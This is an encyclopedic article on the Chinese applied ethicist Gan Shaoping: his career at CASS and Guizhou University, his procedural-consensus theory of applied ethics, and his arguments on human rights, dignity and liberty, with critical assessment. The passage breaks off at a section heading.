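# Gan Shaoping: career and ideas of a Chinese applied ethicist

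## Education in Munich and career in Beijing and Guizhou

Gan Shaoping (甘绍平; Gan is the family name) is a Chinese moral philosopher who works mainly on applied ethics, which deals with concrete moral conflicts in fields such as medicine, business and technology. He earned his doctorate at the University of Munich, spent most of his career in Beijing at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and moved to Guizhou University in south-western China in 2025. CASS is a state research academy made up of institutes, most of which cover a single discipline. Gan belonged to its Institute of Philosophy, which also publishes journals, including *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态). He argues that applied ethics should settle moral conflicts through fair discussion that ends in agreement, and he grounds morality in the rights and liberty of individuals.

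Gan thinks it is a mistake to see applied ethics as a division of labour, as the word "applied" suggests, in which one philosopher builds a theory and another applies it to hospital cases. In the interview *探寻作为自足学科体系的应用伦理学* ("Applied Ethics as a Self-Contained Discipline"), Gan and Jiao (2024) describe the main task as dealing with the tension between conflicting values. Someone who works on such a conflict has to return to the relevant ethical concepts, re-examine them and revise them. If the work succeeds, it produces a set of norms on which people can design institutions or model general conduct.

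In *应用伦理学在民主时代的功能* ("Functions of Applied Ethics in Democratic Times"), Gan traces the demand for applied ethics to moral problems that are new to traditional philosophy and that existing law cannot handle. He adds in *应用伦理学在中国的兴起* ("The Rise of Applied Ethics in China") that people in China care about the subject partly because of its connection with changing social values, and only partly for what it does for ethics as a discipline. He also wants applied ethics to provide arguments, and *应用伦理学的论证问题* ("Problems of Proof in Applied Ethics") begins from Schopenhauer's saying that the business of ethics is to argue and not to appeal.

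### The doctorate

Much of the public information about Gan's life comes from a single page, Guizhou University's *Shaoping GAN* (2025), a staff profile from March. The university wrote it to present a new appointment, so it lists many honours but few ordinary facts. It gives his birthplace as Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, and his hometown as Nanchang, in neighbouring Jiangxi. In Chinese usage, the hometown is usually where the father's family comes from. The profile omits his date of birth, his first degree and the name of his doctoral supervisor.

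Gan's doctorate is better documented. The German National Library holds *Die Philosophie der objektiven Vernunft* ("The Philosophy of Objective Reason"), the first of his two German books, and identifies it as his 1994 Munich dissertation. Ars Una in Neuried, just outside Munich, published the 113-page book the same year. Guizhou University lists it among his monographs without mentioning that it was his dissertation. The university also gets the subtitle slightly wrong, printing *Theorie und Denkweise* instead of *Theorie und Denkart*. Both mean roughly "theory and way of thinking", but the library's wording is safer to cite.

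The library files the thesis under one keyword, *Vernunft* (reason), and neither the title nor the keyword suggests applied ethics. One of Gan's Chinese books, *The End of Traditional Rational Philosophy*, appears from its title to continue the theme, but it is unclear whether it grew out of the dissertation. He seems to have come to applied ethics from the history and theory of reason, not from medicine or law.

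### A primer on Chinese philosophy

Three years later, Gan published *Die chinesische Philosophie* (1997), a primer for Germans on the main philosophers, works, schools and concepts of Chinese thought. It has 137 pages plus front matter. Munich's sinology library lists the publisher as the Wissenschaftliche Buchgesellschaft in Darmstadt and the price as 19.80 marks. Reviewers received a copy published by Primus Verlag, also in Darmstadt, at 24.80 marks. Both versions have the same page count, so they are almost certainly two editions of one book.

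The following year, Christoph Kaderas (1998) reviewed *Die chinesische Philosophie* in NOAG, a Hamburg journal of East Asian studies. He acknowledged that Gan did not claim to write for scholars, but he criticized the book's scholarship. He noted that Gan cited no Western work, relied almost entirely on one Chinese dictionary of philosophy, and quoted the classics mainly from German translations of the 1920s. Gan also presented the mythical ruler Fuxi as an author of the *Yijing*, the ancient book of divination, and assumed that Laozi and Zhuangzi wrote the texts that bear their names, a view sinologists had long abandoned. Kaderas found that, apart from some remarks on Buddhism, the book covered only parts of Confucian teaching and a few ideas from those two Daoist texts.

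Some of the complaints concern reasoning more than scholarship. Kaderas pointed out that Gan used one quotation for opposite purposes. The Confucian thinker Cheng Yi, arguing against the remarriage of widows, had said that starving is a small matter and losing one's virtue a grave one. Gan first presented this as a mark of moral integrity, then some pages later called it absurd. Kaderas also objected to the book's politics, since Gan twice referred readers to the official historical view of the People's Republic and took the voyages of the Ming admiral Zheng He as proof that the Chinese never wished to conquer anyone. Kaderas called that claim untenable and added that Uighurs, Mongols and Tibetans would surely disagree.

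Kaderas gave the book modest praise for being easy to read, having a reliable index and a chronology, and offering beginners a better start than the esoteric titles that bookshops shelve as philosophy. Kaderas thought its greatest strength was that students of Chinese could learn from it how authors in the People's Republic sometimes write the history of philosophy, which is a backhanded compliment. It would be unfair to judge Gan's ethics by a short popular book outside his main field. Still, the criticism that it takes quotations out of context is substantive, because it concerns a habit of argument that a moral philosopher can't simply blame on the format.

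### Posts at CASS

Gan returned to China around 1997, at about the time the primer appeared. This date is an inference from *德国应用伦理学近况* ("The Recent Situation of German Applied Ethics"), in which Gan describes a research stay in 2007 and mentions that he was back in Munich ten years after his return to China. The date is approximate because ten may be a round number.

According to his Guizhou University profile, which gives no dates for these posts, Gan's roles in Beijing included director of the ethics research office at the Institute of Philosophy, deputy director of the institute's academic committee, and vice president of the Chinese Ethics Society, the national association in his field. The profile doesn't mention an editorial post or a professorship at the University of CASS, the academy's teaching arm. His bylines don't show whether he held the professorship, since both the 2024 interview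 and Gan (2022), a short reply to the German philosopher Friedo Ricken in *Contract theory and human dignity*, give only the Institute of Philosophy as his affiliation.

CASS also has a Centre for Applied Ethics. At the start of 2016, Gan was a member and Gong Ying was the director, according to the centre's newsletter, *应伦星空第三期* (2016). It is unclear whether Gan was director at any other time.

The same newsletter reports some of his work in late 2015. In October he gave the first paper at a forum on moral conflict at Southwest University in Chongqing. It discussed how moral rules apply in abnormal conditions, such as a choice between one life and another. He argued that moral considerations still apply in extreme cases, and that such cases call for a closer weighing of aims, consequences and circumstances. In December the Chinese Ethics Society gave him a first prize for "Moral Conflict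 and Ethical Application", his 2012 paper in *Philosophical Research*. Later that month he lectured to the staff and graduate students of an ethics institute in Zhejiang.

Guizhou University lists two further honours, an Excellent Research Achievement Award from CASS and an Outstanding Work Award from a fund for ethics education named after the ethicist Luo Guojie. The three awards show Gan's standing among Chinese ethicists, though two came from bodies in which he held office at some point. Without dates for those offices, it is unclear whether he held them when he received the awards.

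### Munich again, 2007

The research stay lasted three months in the summer of 2007, under an exchange agreement between CASS and the German Research Foundation (DFG). Gan found Munich almost eerily unchanged, except that his professors had retired and some of his fellow students had become professors. As soon as they met, his host, Karl Homann, invited him to give a talk on the rise of applied ethics in China for the Münchner Kompetenzzentrum Ethik, an interdisciplinary ethics centre that the university had set up in July 2005.

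Gan was struck by the timing of the centre's founding. The university set it up while halving the number of chairs in the philosophy department, and housed it in the old philosophy library, which had been his own first stop as a student in Germany. He saw this as part of a wider funding problem. The number of people on doctoral and postdoctoral scholarships in the humanities and social sciences had doubled between 1995 and 2000, public support had then fallen sharply, and the universities of Mannheim and Passau were preparing to close their philosophy departments. Scholars could still get funding if they worked together on a practical problem. A project at Konstanz on the integration of immigrants, for example, received 6.5 million euros a year for about 70 researchers from several disciplines. Gan suspected that the same pressure had led to the creation of the Munich centre and of a similar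 institute, founded at Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2006. His explanation implies that applied ethics flourished in Germany partly because philosophy was in trouble, which fits a little awkwardly with his remark in the paper on China that, thanks to applied ethics, ethicists feel no sense of philosophy's decline.

The centre held lectures, published collections and planned to take doctoral students under supervisors from different disciplines. It also took commissions to work on ethical questions, which interested Gan most as a model for the profession. About seven million Germans had signed documents stating what treatment they would want if they lost consciousness, and such documents can be interpreted in conflicting ways. The centre's ethicists drew on doctors, lawyers and theologians to work out what such a document must contain. They could also advise on whether an insurer should pay for care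 after a serious illness or accident until the patient returns to work or until full recovery.

The centre sometimes took a public stand. On 24 July 2006 the European Union reached a compromise that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells but barred the use of EU research money to extract the cells from embryos. The next day eight professors from the centre, including a Protestant theologian, published a joint statement in support of allowing the research. Gan regarded such judgements on state policy as part of "competence" in ethics.

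Though a secular liberal, Gan wrote that it would be unfair to leave theologians out of the history of applied ethics in the German-speaking world. The Catholic and Protestant churches proposed and funded Europe's first chair of business ethics, at St. Gallen in Switzerland in 1987.

Gan also wrote openly about the risks of the work. Norbert Hoerster, a professor at Mainz, held that the right to life begins only after birth and defended active euthanasia for adult patients. In 1997 and 1998, students in Dortmund and Mainz tried to silence him, his family received constant protest calls, and he needed police protection to leave the house. He eventually retired early. Gan thought the case showed the limits of academic freedom in Germany. He ends the article with the hope that people with different world views can sit down and find out whether they can solve problems together, even though no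 ethical doctrine, religious or secular, can close the gaps between those views. This hope fits his view of applied ethics as a search for agreement.

### Books, papers and the move to Guizhou

Guizhou University credits Gan with six books in Chinese and gives neither dates nor publishers. Besides the book on rational philosophy, two have applied ethics in the title, *Research on Frontier Issues in Applied Ethics* and *Applied Ethics and Philosophical Culture*. The other three are *Ethics of Liberty*, *Ethics of Human Rights* and *Contemporary Construction of Ethics*. A library catalogue and a footnote in the CASS newsletter together settle the details of only one of the six, *Research on Frontier Issues in Applied Ethics* (应用伦理学前沿问题研究):

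- 2002: Jiangxi People's Publishing House
- 2019: second edition, Guizhou University Press, Guiyang, 321 pages

The abstract in the catalogue entry for the second edition of *应用伦理学前沿问题研究* (Gan, 2019) describes the book as the first systematic monograph on its subject in mainland China, which sounds like publisher's copy and is hard to check. According to the entry, the book also won a third-class CASS prize for monographs. The university's profile lists a CASS award, presumably the same one, but omits this detail. A state talent programme for cultural figures funded the new edition. The choice of publisher shows that Gan had a tie to Guizhou at least six years before he took a job there.

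The university credits him with more than 150 papers and states that his work has had a wide impact on theoretical and applied ethics in China, but it gives no bibliography for the figure. Several of the journals it names are CASS publications, including *Philosophical Trends*, from his own institute. This doesn't count against the papers, but it makes the list weaker evidence of his reach than its length suggests. There is some evidence of his impact from outside the university's page. At the Chongqing forum, Chen Zehuan of Shanghai Normal University gave a paper on the cultural roots of applied ethics, with a subtitle that announced a debate with Gan by name. This suggests that Gan's views carried some weight in the field, but one instance doesn't establish the wide impact the university claims.

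Gan joined Guizhou University's School of Philosophy as a distinguished professor in 2025. The interview in *Philosophical Trends* lists him at CASS in July 2024. A year later, *自然性与自主性* ("Naturalness and Autonomy"; Gan 2025), an article on life extension and genetic enhancement in the journal *Academic Monthly*, gives his address as Guizhou. Every footnote in the article cites a German-language publication, even for English-speaking philosophers such as John Harris and Julian Savulescu. Three decades after his doctorate, Gan, whom a Berlin reviewer had once faulted for ignoring Western scholarship altogether, was still doing much of his reading in German.

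## Applied ethics as agreement reached through discussion

Gan's German reading influenced his view of applied ethics as a search for agreement, which Chinese ethicists call procedural-consensus theory (程序共识论). The theory draws heavily on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it for good reasons in a free discussion. Gan set it out in several chapters of his 2002 book on frontier issues, mainly *论应用伦理学* ("On Applied Ethics"), and spent the next few years defending it against colleagues who thought it conceded too much.

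### Why discussion has to decide

Gan writes that people in a traditional village knew one another, lived alike and grew up in a single tradition, so they agreed about morals without choosing to. He calls this factual consensus and thinks modern societies have lost it. Their members hold different values, and for every moral conviction, someone holds the opposite one. They can agree only by weighing arguments and objections, with nobody forcing the result.

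In "Functions of Applied Ethics in Democratic Times", Gan argues on historical grounds against letting a wise authority settle moral questions, though this might seem quicker than discussion. Plato wanted a state built on the idea of the good, Hitler wanted one built on racial purity, and both promised a perfect world. The comparison is harsh on Plato, but Gan objects that in both plans a few people define what is moral and impose it on everyone else, and the plan for society then counts for more than the people living in it. Gan holds that anyone who offers to reveal the final moral truth must first explain what qualifies him to do so. He thinks professional ethicists don't qualify either, because they have no special access to moral truth.

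Gan contrasts discussion with drawing lots, another way people could settle their conflicts. A lottery is impartial, but it ignores what people want or believe, so it is incompatible with autonomy, a person's capacity and right to decide for himself or herself. Discussion looks neutral because it is open to every view, but preferring it to a lottery already expresses respect for each participant's will and rights.

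But autonomy covers only people who can reason and choose. If it were the sole standard, Gan argues, the adults alive today might all approve of human cloning because they stood to gain from it, and cloning would then count as moral. Infants and future generations would have no protection. So he looks for a principle that nobody affected could reject. He rules out a duty to help people in trouble because powerful groups might think they would lose by it. In his view only a prohibition passes the test, and he makes non-harm the core value of applied ethics. His argument is weaker than he suggests. A factory owner who profits from pollution has as much reason to reject a ban on harm as a rich man has to reject a duty to help, and each might one day want the protection of the principle he rejected.

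The last premise is that every decision is provisional, because people can agree widely and still be wrong. Gan's example is Aristotle's view of a slave as living property, which Gan takes to have been the general consensus of the time. Those who think a decision mistaken can appeal to a body such as a constitutional court, or protest in public. Gan writes in his 2006 essay on the rise of applied ethics in China that if their case is persuasive, the next round of discussion will naturally correct the error. This is optimistic, and it depends on courts and a public sphere that are open to such challenges.

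### Ethics committees

Ideally everyone would take part in the discussion, but Gan argues in his chapter on ethics committees that they can't, because there are too many people and most of them know too little. He cites an American survey of 130 students in which 44 per cent believed that an early human embryo has a brain and 21 per cent believed that it can feel. He therefore assigns the discussion to committees. The best-known early ones, such as Britain's Warnock committee, had roughly seven to sixteen members from law, medicine, the churches and social groups. In Germany, 29 hospitals had set up committees for individual cases by the end of 2000.

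The philosopher on a committee is a citizen like the others, but one trained to spot contradictions, circular arguments and bad analogies. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer and Mary Warnock, would limit the job to checking logic in this way. Gan thinks that is too little, because a committee can reason logically and still reach a bad conclusion. He wants the members to start from principles that nearly every moral theory accepts, namely non-harm, autonomy, justice, responsibility and dignity.

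People in a discussion can agree on a decision without agreeing on their reasons. In 1988 an American panel considered whether the government should fund research on using tissue from aborted fetuses to treat Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. The panel approved the funding on conditions that kept the decision to abort separate from the decision to donate. Nobody could pay the woman or tell her who would benefit, and nobody could inform her about donation before she had decided on the abortion. Some members accepted these conditions although they rejected abortion altogether, while others did not object to abortion and only wanted to prevent the sale of fetal tissue.

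If discussion does not produce agreement, the committee votes. Gan borrows a scale on which three quarters of the votes make a strong consensus and two thirds a moderate one. In 2002 he admitted that voting goes against the idea of autonomy, but defended it as the only peaceful way to resolve a deadlock. He views voting more favorably in "Problems of Proof in Applied Ethics", which dates from 2004 or later, and describes majority rule there as a form of respect for the autonomous will of the majority. The vote overrides the will of the minority, who keep the right to object.

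### The dispute with basic-value theory

On 27 February 2004 Gan presented the theory to fellow ethicists at Peking University. Jia Qi's minutes (2004), published as *应用伦理学的勃兴究竟意味着什么* ("What Does the Rise of Applied Ethics Imply"), record a friendly but sceptical audience. Wang Haiming objected that people can unanimously accept a terrible morality, and that ethics exists to tell good moralities from bad ones. Lu Feng saw hardly any difference between an ethics committee and a parliament, and asked what use ethicists were if a vote decided the matter. He Huaihong objected to the idea of balancing interests, because people who fight over abortion hold opposed convictions about life, and convictions don't allow a halfway compromise. Chen Shaofeng worried about who would take part in the discussion. If the state asked ethicists whether China should grow genetically modified crops on a large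 scale, he said, they might form a new elite monopoly with the officials.

Gan answered that members of parliament speak for their parties, whereas members of a committee confront one another's ethical views directly. His example of an untidy compromise was Germany, where he said researchers could not use German embryos for therapeutic cloning but could use imported ones, which he called a double standard. The German law of 2002 in fact concerns imported embryonic stem cells, not embryos. Gan added that those who lost a vote could still write and speak, and might win the next round. He then went further than he needed to by saying that in applied ethics the procedure comes first and values such as non-harm and dignity are secondary.

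By 2006 Gan saw two camps among Chinese scholars. The camp opposed to his own held basic-value theory (基本价值论), the view that applied ethics must also defend and promote substantive values, even against majority opinion. Gan reports that its supporters accept democracy and human rights but also want applied ethics to offer a shared moral ideal, encourage citizens to take up their duties and give direction to a market society that has lost its beliefs. They argue that since a majority can be wrong and existing laws can be unreasonable, philosophers should question what most people take for granted and try to make their own view the future consensus, rather than merely echo public opinion.

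Gan names nobody from this camp, but parts of his summary follow Jiang Chang (2003) almost word for word, so it is unlikely to be a caricature. In *从当代哲学及其应用看应用伦理学的性质* ("Viewing the Nature of Applied Ethics from Contemporary Philosophy and its Application"), Jiang, who headed the philosophy institute at Hubei University, argues that modern civilization has freed people and made them rich, but has also driven them to chase material gain until they exhaust nature and fight over what is left. He thinks philosophy should respond with basic ideas about how to live, and applied ethics should carry these into politics, business, medicine and other fields. He therefore denies that applied ethics can be an independent discipline, which is nearly the opposite of Gan's view.

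Lu Feng returned to the question of expertise in *应用伦理学、伦理知识与生活之道* ("Applied Ethics, Ethical Expertise and the Way for Living"). He criticizes procedural-consensus theorists for denying that applied ethics can supply specialist ethical knowledge, whereas Western ethicists credit it with expert knowledge of moral reasoning. This criticism goes too far when applied to Gan, who grants philosophers expertise in moral reasoning but not authority over the conclusion.

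Gan also had to answer the charge of relativism, since a theory based on agreement seems to justify whatever people agree on. He replied in 2006 that the discussion itself requires people to respect everyone's will and violate no one's rights. He thinks these are the only values a divided society can share, and that a theory based on them can't be relativist. Some critics complained that this emphasis on rights neglects duty and solidarity. Gan answered that people take on duties by choice and because they need one another, and that he prefers such duties to the ones that custom, religion or personal dependence used to enforce.

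The reply answers the objection but changes the theory. In "Problems of Proof" Gan likens the basic moral viewpoint, which gives every person weight, to an axiom of geometry. He makes it the starting point of discussion and says that no majority can threaten it. But then agreement does not make these values binding, and it is hard to see how they could be secondary, as he had told the forum. His dispute with the basic-value camp is reduced to how many values to fix in advance. Gan wants a short list, while his opponents want a fuller account of the good life. He traced the split to deeper commitments, his own side's to liberalism and contract theory and the other side's to virtue ethics and communitarianism, and saw no prospect of reconciling them.

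He did find that both camps want applied ethics to be critical. In his own camp, anyone may challenge any result, and he counts doubt, irony and protest among the forces that keep the procedure going. The basic-value camp expects philosophers to criticize both current practice and their own starting points. Neither side accepts a rule just because it is popular or thinks any doctrine is beyond revision, though Gan has to make an exception for the moral viewpoint itself.

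### An illustration: embryo research

A hypothetical case shows where the two theories differ. A government asks a committee of twelve whether laboratories may take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Taking the cells destroys the embryos. On Gan's model, the committee would proceed roughly as follows.

1. **Facts.** A biologist explains that an early embryo has no nervous system and cannot feel. A basic-value critic has nothing to object to here.
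2. **Fixed values.** The members accept that everyone's basic rights are beyond negotiation. They also accept Gan's rankings, in which a person's life comes before public property and safety before economic gain. These rankings don't tell them whether an embryo has the same right to life as an adult.
3. **Discussion.** Some members hold that an embryo is a human life with the full potential of an adult, so that destroying it violates a right to life. The others agree that it deserves protection, but argue that a being without sensation or foresight must give way to patients. Both groups appeal to human rights.
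4. **Compromise.** The committee looks for conditions that both groups can live with, such as the couple's consent and a ban on payment.
5. **Vote.** Eight members approve the research on these conditions and four oppose it. That is two thirds, a moderate consensus.
6. **Correction.** The four publish their dissent, and opponents of the research take the matter to the constitutional court. A later committee may decide differently.

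The critic would object to the vote because what eight people think has no bearing on whether the embryo has a right to life. Gan could agree, because he claims only that the result is acceptable for now, and the critic can spend the coming years trying to change people's minds. Their disagreement so far is therefore fairly mild.

Correction is a harder problem for Gan, because a later ruling can stop the research but can't bring back the embryos. He holds that applied ethics should forbid irreversible harm to people's rights, and gives human cloning as an example. If embryos have a right to life, destroying them is also irreversible harm of this kind. But to know whether the ban applies, the committee would have to know whether embryos have that right, and it is voting on that question because it couldn't answer it.

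Gan also gives a reason to distrust the eight. He concedes that committees consist of autonomous adults, whose wishes will strongly influence the result. He adds that committees draw on a "public morality" in which the living come before future people, humans before animals and, in immigration policy, one's own ethnic group before others. He treats this as part of the background that makes consensus possible. A basic-value critic would reply that philosophers ought to question such preferences.

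### What Gan keeps of Aristotle

Virtue ethics, which Gan saw behind the basic-value camp, puts good character before rules. In *The Destiny of Modern Virtue Ethics*, Gan (2010) distinguishes three forms that the revival of Aristotle has taken since the 1980s: a communitarian form, a universalist form, and one centred on phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a particular situation. He respects the attempt to raise the moral spirit of society but expects it to end as a fantasy, because its method doesn't suit the way modern societies hold their rules and values together. This fits his view in 2002 that a framework of procedures now serves the function that religion or nationalism might once have served.

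He thinks practical wisdom is worth keeping for moral conflicts, as a model of balanced judgement that an ethics of principles can draw on. He was more critical of it in 2002. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had proposed medical ethics, with its attention to single cases, as the model for all applied ethics. Gan replied that practical wisdom is only a "second-line" ethics, which finds the best route to a goal but can't determine what the goal should be. He also thought Toulmin had misunderstood applied ethics, which deals mainly with public and institutional conduct. In 2010 Gan still puts principles first, but he seems to give practical wisdom a part in weighing them against one another.

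In "Problems of Proof", Gan also adopted the virtue tradition's principle of caring for others. He thought contract theory needed this supplement because people who bargain for mutual benefit have little reason to include those who can offer them nothing.

### Middle-level principles and reflective equilibrium

*Procedural Ethics in Applied Ethics* restates Gan's earlier theory and is probably by him, though this is unconfirmed. The database entry doesn't name the author, but it gives the CASS Institute of Philosophy as the author's address, and the argument closely follows Gan's 2002 chapter. The paper argues that people with different values can start only from a neutral procedure, but adds that this procedure is not actually neutral, because it rests on freedom and puts justice before goodness. Gan had already made this point two years before Yang Tongjin said at the 2004 forum that neutrality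 was a cover for majority rule, so it need not be a concession to Yang. The paper's claim about the results of discussion is slightly stronger than Gan's in 2002, when he called them only morally acceptable. It now holds that the consensus may not be moral truth but has a certain degree of moral correctness.

*Principle Ethics in Applied Ethics* (Gan 2024), a five-page English paper with a longer Chinese version, marks a larger change. In it, Gan looks for a path between deduction, which derives every answer from one supreme principle, and casuistry, which compares new cases with settled ones. He had called casuistry effective but limited in "Problems of Proof". Many conflicts in applied ethics are new, so there is no earlier case to consult, and even where there is one, someone has to explain why the earlier decision was right.

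His solution is to use middle-level principles, between abstract moral theory and single cases. Four are classic principles of medical ethics: non-harm, beneficence, justice and autonomy. Gan adds human rights, dignity, privacy and responsibility, which are newer but widely recognized. He calls all of these principles self-evident and bases them on moral intuition. People must interpret and weigh them for each case.

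This is hard to reconcile with Gan's statement to the forum in 2004 that morality does not exist in people's heads beforehand and that they construct it by arguing about particular conflicts. It is more consistent with his comparison of the moral viewpoint to an axiom. The flexible weights raise another difficulty. In 2002 non-harm was the basis of all the other principles, and in 2006 human rights were the final standard for every norm in applied ethics. In 2024 both appear in a list of eight. If circumstances can reduce the weight of human rights, his answer to relativism loses the fixed standard it depends on, unless he exempts human rights from the weighing.

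In the 2024 interview, Gan adopts reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles, beliefs and intuitions to one another until they cohere. If a principle leads to a conclusion that seems monstrous, for example, one either revises the principle or, after more thought, gives up the intuition. The English abstract describes the method as combining deduction with "skeptical theory", probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for casuistry. Wu Xinwen had reported in *反思应用伦理学* ("Reflecting on Applied Ethics", 2003) that most applied ethicists accepted the method. Gan had expressed a similar idea in 2002, when he wrote of weighing the options to find the best result under given conditions, and he repeats the phrase almost unchanged in the interview.

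Reflective equilibrium and procedural consensus still differ. One person can reach equilibrium alone, and a committee can then vote the result down. The two are compatible if equilibrium describes how participants should reason, and they decide through discussion what they may do together. The interview suggests this view, since Gan still describes the goal as moral consensus suited to the situation, not moral truth. He also keeps a universal morality that all human beings could accept. This gives him an answer to Lei Yi, who had pointed out at the 2004 forum that countries with different cultures use quite different procedures to decide on therapeutic cloning and euthanasia. Gan can accept that they reach different answers, as long as none violates their shared morality.

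## Human rights, dignity and liberty

The morality that Gan thinks all human beings could accept consists mainly of individual rights. He wrote two books on the subject, *Ethics of Human Rights* and *Ethics of Liberty*. There is little public information about the content of either book, so his papers on the same topics are the best guide to their arguments. In a 2009 paper on two controversies about human rights, he describes the ethics of human rights as a field that studies what these rights contain, how people can justify them and how they conflict. His later work on liberty makes freedom the purpose of morality as a whole.

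### What makes a right a human right

Gan starts from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of a right as a claim. The holder of a right can insist on a particular good, if necessary with the help of sanctions, and someone else has to answer for the right. A human right is a claim of this kind to one's basic interests. Everyone has it, regardless of nationality, status, ability or effort.

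Many Chinese scholars hold that rights and duties are inseparable, and some fault the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for neglecting duties. Gan thinks this overlooks what is special about human rights. He relies on Kant's idea of a subjective right, the capacity to put other people under an obligation. If a prisoner has a human right, his guards have an obligation to him, whether or not he has done his own duty.

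The other controversy is whether human rights are legal or moral rights. Habermas treats them as legal rights, because a right needs courts and penalties to enforce it and moral disapproval is a weak penalty. Gan objects that rights created by one state's legislation protect only that state's citizens, so Habermas has to hope for a world republic to make them universal. The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat treats human rights as moral rights, which people have even where the law ignores them. But he pays little attention to political participation, without which nobody would turn the moral rights into law. Gan concludes that human rights are both moral and legal. Because they are moral, people have them before any legislature or committee meets, and this gives his procedural-consensus theory the limit on majorities that it needs.

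### From the individual to duties

Gan, then a professor at the University of CASS, gives his fullest derivation of morality in a 2022 paper on how modern societies construct it. He recalls that Chinese ethicists used to assign duties to ethics and rights to law. He calls this division absurd because he sees law as the part of morality that courts enforce. In his account, traditional duties such as a son's piety and a minister's loyalty served the survival of the group. That survival was no longer the most pressing concern once industry and markets drew people out of the village and the clan, so he begins his derivation with the individual.

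Gan holds that all lives are equal in value because each person is unique and irreplaceable. Doctors short of resources should therefore choose patients by urgency and likely benefit, not by rank, and nobody may take a criminal's organs to save a Nobel laureate. Individuals also have interests, and the most basic are life, property and freedom. An interest becomes a right when it is important, people share it, and there is a party from whom they can claim its protection. For human rights, that party is the state or a union of states.

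Gan derives duties from rights. Everyone wants others to respect their rights, so everyone owes others the same respect. People then settle these duties by contract. They agree not to harm one another, to deal fairly and to help when necessary, and they exclude those who break the agreement from its benefits. The first two duties hold everywhere and always, but the duty to help depends on a person's means and situation, and Gan would not force anyone even to give blood.

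In the last step of his argument, Gan connects freedom to morality. A free person can choose to do wrong, but Gan expects a rational person to keep moral rules because they protect his own long-term interests. Gan concludes that freedom is the source of morality, because people make the rules themselves, and also its purpose, because the rules exist to protect freedom.

Gan presents this argument as a thought experiment. He claims that rational people would have reason to agree to the contract, not that anyone ever did. Only the first step, the rise of the individual in industrial society, is a historical claim.

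The derivation is weakest where it moves from rights to duties. I have good reason to want everyone else to respect my rights, but that gives me no reason to respect theirs when I can cheat unnoticed. Gan attributes such cheating to short-sightedness and even to a kind of mental illness, and he wants a tight net of institutions and public opinion to deter it. But he rejects Kant's pure practical reason, which ignores self-interest, in favour of ordinary practical reason, which serves it. By that standard, successful cheating is rational, so freedom leads to morality only where penalties deter people from cheating.

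### Liberty, life and the limits of contract

In the 2022 paper Gan ranks freedom above life, arguing that animals are alive too but only human beings are free. As evidence, he writes that more British than American passengers died on the *Titanic* because the British politely let others board the lifeboats first. He adds that police may shoot a criminal to protect the public but may never torture a suspect in custody, whatever the benefit. Neither example is strong evidence for this ranking. The first doesn't support it because the passengers died for courtesy rather than liberty. In the second, the police may not kill a suspect in custody either, so the rule depends on whether he is still dangerous, not on whether liberty outranks life.

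The ranking is also new. In a 2005 paper on the value of life, Gan called the right to life the basis and starting point of all other human rights. He already gave autonomy a large role, holding that a terminally ill patient could ask for euthanasia and that anyone could refuse to die for others. But he thought bystanders should try to save a healthy person from suicide, because in that case the right to life comes before self-determination.

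The 2005 paper contains a good argument against using contracts to settle questions of life and death. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing who they will be. They would all agree that a few should die to save many, because each would probably be among the many. But suppose the veil lifts and someone learns that he is one of the few. Gan asks why he should keep a promise he would have made only in ignorance. He concludes that contracts are suitable for deciding about interests, for which people can be compensated, but not about lives.

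He therefore bases the ban on killing a few to save many on the value of each life, which he considers infinite. Fifty lives don't add up to more than one. His hardest case is that of two climbers on one rope. The lower one loses his footing, and the upper one may not cut the rope even if both will otherwise die. (Gan still accepts the death penalty for murder, because the state then kills nobody innocent.)

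In 2022 he keeps the ban and again bases it on each person's uniqueness, before he introduces the contract. This is a sound way around his own objection, but it means the contract justifies less than he says, because the most important prohibition in his ethics doesn't depend on anyone's agreement.

### Care for the weak

Infants are especially hard to fit into a contract for mutual benefit. In a 2006 paper on the boundary of human rights, Gan took this problem from the German contract theorist Peter Stemmer. Stemmer required members of the moral community to have interests, be able to reason and be able to act. Infants, future people and animals each fail at least one of these conditions. Stemmer would protect infants through adults' interest in them, so that anyone who neglects a baby wrongs the other adults and not the baby.

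Gan found this too fragile, because adults might give up that interest in a disaster, so he looked for one that they can't give up. Everyone able to sign a contract was once a helpless child in somebody's care, and he thought this gives all adults a built-in interest in passing that care on. However, past care is a reason for gratitude, which isn't the same as an interest, and some children receive very little care. Gan left animals outside the community. People may agree among themselves to treat animals well, but anyone who breaks the agreement wrongs only other people.

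Gan returned to the problem in his reply to Friedo Ricken, who had written on Kant's influence on contemporary moral philosophy. He grants that a contract for mutual protection leaves out altruism and care for the weak, which bring the giver no return. He traces this objection to the eighteenth-century thinkers Joseph Butler and David Hume. He also notes Hume's point that other people's pain and need move us to act morally too.

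Gan begins his answer with Ricken's reading of Kant. Kant imagined a realm of ends, a community in which all rational members make the moral law as equals. Ricken treats contract theory as an interpretation of this idea and holds that the members would care most about guaranteeing human dignity. Dignity means that a person is an end in himself and not merely a tool for someone else's purposes. Gan infers that we must respect people even when they are of no use to us.

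He then turns to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who replaced the bargain with a test: an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Gan argues that altruism and moral intuitions, which the older contract theory could not explain, pass this test although they have nothing to do with self-interest.

Scanlon's test fixes one fault in Gan's 2002 theory, which let powerful groups veto a duty to help simply because they might lose by it. Under Scanlon's test, the possibility of losing out isn't enough to reject a duty. For example, a man who would only have to miss lunch to take an injured stranger to hospital can't reasonably reject the duty to do so, however much he dislikes it.

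But the test replaces the kind of contract Gan uses elsewhere, although he presents it as completing contract theory. The people in Scanlon's theory want to be able to justify themselves to others, so they already take others seriously. In the 2022 derivation, people keep the rules for their own long-term benefit, and Gan gives three reasons for helping others: we owe a debt to those who raised us, we may need help ourselves one day, and the poor may revolt if the rich always refuse. Someone who helps the poor for fear of a revolt isn't treating them as ends in themselves. The reply to Ricken therefore answers the objection for Scanlon's theory, but not for Gan's own derivation.

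Infants also remain a difficulty, since they can't reject anything. In Gan's 2022 account, rational adults claim rights on behalf of infants and incurably ill patients because both groups belong to the human family. This rule is sensible, but it relies on species membership, which contract theorists reject as a basis for rights, as Gan himself pointed out in 2006.

### Dignity and three German disputes

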